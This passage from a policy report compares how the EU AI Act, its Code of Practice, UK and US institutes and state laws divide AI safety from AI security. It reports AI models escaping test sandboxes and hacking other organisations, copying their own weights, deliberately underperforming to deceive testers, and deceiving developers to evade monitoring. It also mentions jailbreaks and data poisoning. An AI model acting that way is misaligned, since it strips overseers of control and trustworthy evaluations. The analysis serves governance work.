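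It is hard to say whether EASA or the German airlines are right. EASA lists four significant events in about fifteen years, too few to show whether a second person prevents more harm than the extra door openings allow. BEA noted that a second person may make suicide harder, but also that some pilots had deliberately crashed with a colleague beside them. EASA did not commission its three-year study of how security measures affect safety until 2022, two decades after the doors were introduced. International Airport Review's *EASA appoints consortium to study security measures on aviation safety* (2022) called it the first of its kind.

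### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees both faults and hacking in medical devices, but having a single regulator did not prevent a gap in security. The FDA's quality rules already required manufacturers to analyse risks when they validated a design, and nothing in the rules excluded attacks. Yet the FDA had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress made it a legal duty. Qi and colleagues argue that both steps were necessary because the existing risk assessments had not covered security.

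A conscientious manufacturer could easily protect a device against accidents but leave it open to attack. Suppose an insulin pump takes dosage commands by radio, and a safety engineer adds a checksum to catch interference. The checksum would detect commands corrupted by accident, but it wouldn't stop a stranger from ordering a fatal dose, because the stranger could compute a valid checksum for the forged command.

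Unlike FDA guidance, the 2022 statute is binding. It requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, along with a list of the device's software components. Qi and colleagues tell this history in a few sentences and do not say how many insecure devices reached patients. Still, Congress's decision to legislate eight years after the guidance suggests that lawmakers didn't think advice was enough.

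### Two standards for one car

Carmakers use separate engineering standards for malfunctions and attacks. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 by the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021 with the engineering society SAE International, covers attacks on those electronics. The risk of a car's brakes slamming on by themselves on a motorway falls under ISO 26262 when the cause is a malfunction and under ISO/SAE 21434 when it is an attack.

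Under ISO 26262, a safety engineer gives the hazard three ratings. Severity, S, runs from 0 to 3 and measures how badly people could be hurt. Exposure, E, runs from 0 to 4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, C, runs from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning that drivers could seldom avoid the harm. A table in the standard converts the ratings into a grade, called an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the engineering must be. When no rating is 0, the table gives the same result as a simple sum:

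S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding grade; 9 gives C; 8 gives B; 7 gives A.

Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Suppose the motorway hazard scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is grade D. If the malfunction were dangerous only in a situation drivers hardly ever met, the exposure score would fall to 1, the sum to 7 and the grade to A.

A security engineer using ISO/SAE 21434 can start from the same unwanted braking, and rates the possible injuries on a scale taken from ISO 26262. The engineer also considers financial, operational and privacy damage, but rates attack feasibility instead of exposure. The rarity of a driving situation offers little protection if an attacker can wait for it. Feasibility can be rated by the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the car and opportunity for access that an attacker would need.

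The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity teams. The security team can learn from the safety team's list of hazards what an attacker might try to cause. If the security team then adds a cryptographic check to every braking message, the safety team has to confirm that the brakes still respond in time.

Neither standard fully covers a car whose camera works as designed but mistakes a pale lorry for the sky, because nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked. The industry wrote a third standard, ISO 21448, for such hazards. Many accidental failures of AI models are more like the camera's mistake than like a broken part.

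### Which lessons apply to AI

Qi and colleagues acknowledge the objection that AI differs too much from other industries for such comparisons, but reply that governments make them anyway. For instance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises AI developers to take cues on safety from transport and healthcare.

The medical-device lesson is the easiest to apply to AI, because it is about how people read rules. A law that requires an AI developer to assess "risk" should state that the assessment must cover both accidents and attacks, even if one regulator is in charge of both. BEA's agreement with the justice ministry is also worth copying, since investigators may not know at first whether someone caused an AI failure deliberately. They could agree in advance when to give evidence to the police, and that the safety inquiry will continue regardless.

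The carmakers' method would suit the hospital's triage assistant reasonably well, because the assistant has a defined job. The hospital can estimate how often patients arrive with heart attacks, how much harm a wrong ranking would do, and whether a nurse would notice in time. The developer of the general-purpose model inside the assistant cannot make these estimates for the model as a whole. Other customers use the same model to write software or answer chemistry questions, so exposure and controllability have no single value. The developer can analyse particular hazards, such as help with biological weapons, but it has to choose them without a fixed list of uses.

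A bigger obstacle is that AI models lack separate components. BEA could use the flight data to rule out technical faults, and a carmaker can often trace a failure to one controller and replace it. Investigators can seldom do either with a model's weights. If the assistant underrates chest pain in women, the training data may have contained too few suitable records, or somebody may have planted false cases in it, and inspecting the weights may not reveal which. Retraining might fix the mistake but introduce another. A component list like the one in the 2022 statute would include the model but not such flaws. Governments that send AI accidents to one office and attacks to another should therefore let either office act before anyone has established the cause.

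The cockpit door shows why it helps to ask, about any AI security measure, what happens if the trusted person or system is the one that fails. Restricting who can change a model keeps thieves and saboteurs out, but it also gives more power to the few people who still have access.

Ding's finding applies only partly to AI. AI companies can share methods for measuring accidents without disclosing how they protect their model weights. But an AI failure report usually reveals more about how to attack the model than a nuclear plant's accident procedures reveal about its guards. For example, if a supplier publishes the exact wordings that confuse its triage assistant, hospitals can avoid them, but an extortionist can also copy them into a referral letter.

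## How does European Union law divide safety from security?

The European Union covers AI accidents and AI attacks in one law, the AI Act of 2024. One set of rules applies to AI systems that do sensitive work, such as a hospital's triage assistant, and another applies to the general-purpose models inside them. The rules for systems treat faults and attacks separately. The Code of Practice that accompanies the rules for the most capable models classes defences against misuse as "safety" and uses "security" only for protecting the model itself.

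### The assistant and the model inside it

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if its use could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams or sorts CVs, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The triage assistant is also high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

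Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means withstanding outsiders who exploit the system's weaknesses, for example by poisoning its training data or crafting inputs that make it err. The article therefore requires the supplier to deal with both the assistant's failure to recognise heart attacks in women, which is a matter of accuracy, and the intruder's rewritten instructions, which are a matter of cybersecurity.

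The supplier still has time because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment postponed most high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", which is one of the main ways a system is classed as high-risk. A system that only assists users no longer counts automatically if its failure or malfunction would not endanger anyone. That leaves some doubt about whether a system counts if it endangers people only when an attacker controls it.

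The delay does not affect general-purpose models, whose rules have applied since August 2025. The strictest ones cover models with "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, gives the providers of these models four duties:

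- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track and report serious incidents
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

As of December 2026, the EU can therefore enforce these duties against the developer of a systemic-risk model used in the triage assistant, but it cannot yet enforce Article 15 against the assistant's supplier.

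### From a list of risks to a report

Article 55 is short, and the Code of Practice gives developers a more detailed way to comply with it. Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

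The Code is voluntary. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed all of it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text. A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risk, then takes each model through a series of steps, before release at the latest.

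To identify risks, the developer lists what could go wrong for public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It adds the four risks that the Code specifies for every model, and writes scenarios for how each risk might come about.

To analyse the risks, the developer gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model. In the same tests, they must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms to deceive them. The Code calls working out how harm could occur "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

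The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the results with risk tiers that it sets itself in advance, mainly by what a model can do. It has to justify these tiers to the regulator, the Commission's AI Office. It also has to leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or someone gets round its safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

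**Mitigate.** The Code divides the remedies into safety mitigations, under Commitment 5, and security mitigations, under Commitment 6.

By the time it releases a model, the developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. No one has to establish intent first. If a patient dies after the triage assistant ranks her too low, the model's developer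 has ten days to report the death, whether the cause was poor training data or an intruder.

### The four specified risks

Two of the four risks mainly concern people who mean harm. The Code defines **cyber offence** as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automatically finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear** risk is largely about making weapons more destructive or easier for malicious actors to obtain. But its definition covers "attacks or accidents", so it could also include a release caused by a well-meaning laboratory that followed a model's bad advice.

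**Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because the model is misaligned, deceives them or resists changes to its goals. The definition does not require a malicious person.

**Harmful manipulation** covers the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. A government could maliciously use a model to manipulate another country's voters, but a model could also manipulate people without being instructed to. The Code lists a tendency to manipulate or deceive among the model traits that can create systemic risk.

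The Code treats a model's vulnerability to theft as a source of risk, not as one of the four risks themselves, because a thief could use stolen weights to launch a cyberattack or develop a weapon. Its other sources of risk include misalignment, unreliable performance, poor infrastructure security, and the number and motivation of malicious actors. Developers therefore assess accidents and attacks together, and the Code separates safety from security only in its remedies.

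### Where the Code draws the line

Commitment 5 covers measures that affect what a model does and who may use it. Examples include filtering training data, monitoring requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and allowing only vetted users access. These measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or attempts to retrain the model to stop refusing. Commitment 6 covers cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, to limit the risks of unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

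The result differs considerably from a division by intent.

| Case | Divided by intent | Under the Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone asks a model for help with a biological weapon, and it complies. | Security | Safety |
| Someone jailbreaks the model to get the same help. | Security | Safety |
| A thief copies the weights. | Security | Security |
| An employee leaks the weights by accident. | Safety | Security |
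| A misaligned model copies its own weights to an outside server. | Safety | Security, and also a loss-of-control risk |

The two methods agree only on how to classify the thief. The Code is closer to Qi and colleagues' test, which depends on whether the world or the system needs protection, but it differs on jailbreaks because it puts guardrails under safety, while Qi and colleagues count a broken guardrail as a security failure.

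The Act itself, by contrast, links jailbreaks to security. Recital 115, which is explanatory and not binding in itself, includes the circumvention of safety measures among the things that cybersecurity protection should take into account. The classification makes little practical difference to a company that follows the whole chapter, since it has to defend against jailbreaks anyway. It matters more to someone who reads only one line of a company's report, because a developer could meet all its security commitments with a model that is easy to jailbreak, and its "safety" measures may be aimed mostly at criminals.

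Commission officials also use "safe" in this broad sense. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in July 2026 that models with high cyber capabilities "must be safe" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

European Union law can treat one measure that protects a model's weights as safety and another as security. A developer's decision not to publish the weights at first is a safety measure, but encrypting them to prevent theft is a security measure. The distinction is practical because deciding whether to publish a model means judging what the public might do with it, while encrypting it is a job for the company's cybersecurity staff.

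### The attacker a developer must plan for

Under Commitment 6, each signatory sets a Security Goal, which states whom its defences are meant to stop. The goal must include insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the company expects. The Code describes the non-state attacker in some detail:

- skills roughly comparable to those of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
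- several months to spend on the operation
- a budget of up to €1 million for it
- major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the target

This describes a well-funded criminal gang better than a lone hacker. The first item is about ability, so two people whose AI tools let them do the work of ten would presumably also count.

The Code has no similar description of a foreign intelligence service. A developer that expects one to attack must include it in the Security Goal, but can decide for itself how capable that attacker is. The Code suggests following relevant guidance, such as a report by the American research organisation RAND on securing model weights.

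Commitment 5 does not define a standard attacker. Developers must test their safeguards against the kinds of people in their own risk scenarios, but the Code does not specify how long a safeguard should withstand attack or how much it should cost to break. A figure like FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of a jailbreak would make "sufficiently robust" easier to check. Currently, the AI Office has a shared minimum for judging a company's defences against theft, but must judge its defences against jailbreaks case by case.

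Appendix 4 lists the security measures. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypt the weights, restrict access to them, and test the defences by red-teaming. They may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Most of the measures protect confidentiality. Some protect integrity, such as checks for tampering with training data, but none specifically addresses a flood of junk requests that makes a model unavailable. Such an attack could be as dangerous as a theft for a hospital that relies on the model.

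The Code exempts a model from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free. But the Code does not specify how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming. The exemption also removes the commitment to guard against sabotage, although a better free model does not help customers using a sabotaged model. Article 55 has no such exemption, so the Commission could still find a company's cybersecurity inadequate.

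### When the insider is the model

The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, industrial spies and senior management. Both people and models can carry out "hostile operations" if they have access to sensitive resources. Accidental leaks also count as insider threats, even though they involve no hostile intent.

Appendix 4 of the Code requires protection against models that copy their own weights out of storage or sabotage the company's work. Signatories run background checks on staff who could reach the weights, and run models in sandboxes (closed computing environments). The Code uses the term "(self-)exfiltration" both when a thief takes the weights and when the model does, and sets the same five-day deadline for reporting either.

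This arrangement is sensible because a locked-down server can prevent both theft and a misaligned model from copying itself. Such copying is a safety problem by origin, but the engineers who can prevent it are often the same ones who keep thieves out. The developer also has to address the misalignment under Commitment 5, for example by defending against the model's ability to subvert its other safeguards.

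The wording fits less well when an agent escapes its sandbox and breaks into another company's systems without copying its own weights out. Commitment 6 covers unauthorised access to the developer's own model, so the harm to the other company falls under loss of control or cyber offence. The failed sandbox, however, is listed as a security measure.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

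The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. The Code also covers theft by both people and models.

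By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Asked about the incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

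Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel in October that the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. She included under security whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

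On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Office may find it hard to supervise many developers this closely. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had backed a proposal for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 on the Act overall. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules for systemic risk, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the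 computing threshold within a few years.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out in October that the Act may not apply to the incidents due to be investigated. Both happened during testing, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Article 2(8) removes these activities from the Act's scope, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Some lawyers argue on this basis that the Commission cannot act.

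People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) provides another argument. Some models that a company uses only for internal processes do not count as being on the market, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

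Neither argument is conclusive. The duty to assess development risks could apply only to models that a company sells or goes on to sell, and running a test is not obviously the same as using a model internally. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose to gather data. An agent that accidentally escapes a test and hacks a real company hardly fits that definition.

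The Commission's case would be stronger if the agents ran on models that were already on sale. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer could not easily claim that a test version of a released product is a separate research model. However, the Code cannot extend the Act, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that its guidelines are not binding, although it will base its enforcement on them.

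The answer will affect security as much as safety. On the lawyers' broadest reading, the Act would not require a developer to protect a new model's weights until the model went on the market, even though a thief who copied them a week before launch would get much the same model as a week after.

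## How do the United Kingdom, the United States and China divide the two?

The United Kingdom, the United States and China have no single AI law as broad as the European Union's. They divide AI safety from AI security through the remits of government institutes, voluntary frameworks and, in the United States, state laws. The British and American governments also often use "security" to mean national security, which covers far more than protecting models from theft.

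### Britain's AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute had tested frontier models since late 2023. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit". The risks he listed were all forms of misuse: AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

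In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation. He wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes. But he kept one risk that does not depend on criminals. Both the statement and the letter cite the first International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come "from the models themselves", and Kyle argued that the country could not ignore this while putting AI into critical infrastructure. The British use of "security" therefore includes loss of control, which is a safety problem in the narrower sense.

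Kyle's remit leaves out bias, so it excludes some failures that could kill people. One example is the triage assistant's blind spot for heart attacks in women, which comes from bias in its data.

Two organisations criticised the new name straight away, for different reasons. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator. The center, an American advocacy group, worried about models that malfunction while running water systems, electricity grids or financial markets. It compared focusing on misuse to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. It published this on the day of the announcement, when it had to rely on the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The release did not mention risks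 from the models themselves, but it quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, was more concerned about defence. The renamed UK institute would work with the defence ministry's scientists just as AI companies were starting to supply armed forces. Khlaaf warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear a model before it was ready. Frontier models have security weaknesses, and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

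### What the institute has published since

The institute's later work mostly answers the Center for AI Policy. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has chapters on safeguards and loss of control. It tracks how well models released since 2023 perform simplified versions of two worrying tasks: copying themselves onto other computers, and doing AI research that would speed up AI development. Neither test involves a human attacker. In 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems acting as their developers intend.

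In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how people might lose the ability to check what models do. The study draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities, and covers three activities: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A hospital would need all three whether its AI assistant had gone wrong by itself or an intruder had tampered with it.

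Work on misuse has also continued. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British technology trade association, notes that safeguards against biological misuse have improved significantly in some systems, but that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two biology studies from October 2026. One found that filtering the training data of openly available protein models is an effective safeguard, though further training may undo it. The other tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which would make restricting access to the original tools less effective than it appears.

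The institute dropped "safety" from its name but still describes itself as the world's largest government team working on "AI safety and security research" (AI Security Institute). It has not limited itself to studying crimes, as was feared. But the center's examples were water plants and power grids, and none of the studies above tests a model used in systems like those. They examine what a frontier model can do and whether anyone could stop it. They do little to address ordinary mistakes in ordinary products, such as the triage assistant's.

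Khlaaf's criticism is harder to judge. The institute publicly reports breaking the safeguards of every system it tests, so it is not simply declaring them safe. But the press release announcing its new name also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The institute also depends on companies' cooperation, and a company that expects an unfavourable result can currently decline to take part. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, statutory powers for model access and a power to stop dangerous activity.

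The National Cyber Security Centre, rather than the AI Security Institute, is mainly responsible for protecting the models themselves from theft. Britain's AI Security Institute is therefore not the main authority on AI security as Lin and colleagues define it. Two weeks before the institute was renamed, the government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, including tampering with training data and unauthorised access to models.

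### Washington drops the word "safety"

In June 2025 the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". CAISI remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security", but he still made national security the centre of CAISI's work. It was to test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for backdoors in foreign models, and oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. The announcement did not mention misalignment.

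As in Britain, much of the technical work continued. The institute published its study of agent hijacking in January 2025 under its old name, and CAISI later followed with the public red-teaming competition. CAISI also gave more attention to foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The same evaluation measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives. CAISI treated this as a national security question, though the British institute would probably have avoided it as a free speech issue.

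NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, separates safety from security more clearly than either institute's name does. It lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as two of the seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The others concern reliability, accountability, explanation, privacy and fairness.

NIST's framework takes its definition of safety from an international standard: a system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The definition does not refer to intent, so read literally it covers a patient harmed by an attack as well as one harmed by a fault. NIST's safety advice includes being able to shut down or change a system that departs from its intended behaviour, which makes loss of control largely a safety matter.

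A system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. NIST's examples of security threats include poisoned training data and stolen models. A system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected events or changes and return to normal. The hospital's server room needs to be resilient to both a burst pipe and an overload of junk requests. Because NIST pairs security with resilience, the hospital can plan for recovery in one place, whatever caused the damage.

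The fairness characteristic covers some accidents that would otherwise fall under safety alone. The assistant's mistake about women is unsafe because it endangers patients, and unfair because it endangers one group more than another. A supplier can assess it under either heading, or miss it because each team assumes the other is handling it. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from the framework. These subjects overlap with those Kyle had left out of the British institute's remit five months earlier.

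Misuse of an intact system does not clearly belong under either characteristic. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, with a separate entry for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its entry on information security combines attacks on the AI system with attacks that the system makes easier, such as automated hacking. The two kinds of attack need different measures, since encrypting a model's weights does not stop a paying customer from using the model to write malicious software.

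### California and New York

The strictest American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

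- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The first item mostly concerns misuse and the third concerns loss of control. The second could be either, because someone may have told the model to attack and then left it alone, or the model may have started the attack by itself. A hacker who closely directs a model throughout an attack does not clearly fit any of the three, although the EU's definition of cyber offence would cover it. The list also leaves out ordinary mistakes. If a flaw in the triage assistant killed 60 patients in one night, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the law, because the underlying model would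 not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control.

California's SB 53 uses "safety" broadly. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Must someone already be hurt? |
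| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of a model's weights | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Yes, or major property damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | No |

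California's SB 53 requires developers to report a deceptive model even if no one has been hurt, but they don't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident until it leads to death or injury. Authorities would by then have lost time they could have used to warn likely targets. The EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone has been injured. SB 53 does require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from both insiders and outsiders, so its provisions for preventing theft are stronger than those for responding to it.

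New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a wider reporting duty. The version legislators passed in June 2025 counted the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights as a "safety incident" if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The definition also covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and a critical failure of its controls. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought its definitions close to California's. The amended law keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

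Like the EU, both states cover misuse, weight theft and dangerous model behaviour in one law, but they set a much higher threshold for harm. The laws' effect will depend on how the states enforce them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### The White House Accord

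On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Developers monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently, and a committee of the company's board oversees all of it.

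The accord lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks together with alignment. It also asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways". Three of the signatories had disclosed test incidents in which their models reached outside systems, and Anthropic alone had reported four. The accord treats such incidents as failures of control over a model, and does not require anyone to first classify them as safety or security. The risks Mascellino lists do not include the theft of model weights.

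The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility".

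According to Mascellino, the signatories will also meet regularly to work out common safety standards. These are needed most for alignment, because an auditor can compare a company's protection against intruders with long-established security standards, but has no such standards for judging whether a model is aligned.

### Proposals for a federal law

Outsiders cannot yet tell how the US federal government's tests of frontier models divide safety from security. An executive order in June 2026 led to a voluntary testing framework, which the White House finalised in August but had not published by September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to release it.

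Legislative proposals usually group accidents caused by very capable models with attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a federal framework and lists cyber offence, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment among "threats to national security". Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, formed a group in November to address catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) uses both "safe" and "secure" in its title and covers "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". Describing misalignment as a threat to national security probably makes it easier for politicians who distrust safety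 regulation to support action. It also makes it easy to overlook problems that don't threaten the nation, such as a flaw in a hospital's software that endangers patients.

A draft Senate bill would go further than the accord. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws, so its definitions could replace those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

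*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in November, is the most detailed attempt to rate both kinds of danger on one scale. It names no author or sponsor. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, used similar language that month when he called for "safeguards and independent examiners" in AI companies and drew a comparison with nuclear weapons (Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*), but this does not establish that he published the framework. The framework is a policy outline with no legal force.

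Under the proposal, NIST would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI models within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to models and facilities. They would test whether the safeguards matched each model's hazard level and protected the model from theft and misuse. They would examine only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions.

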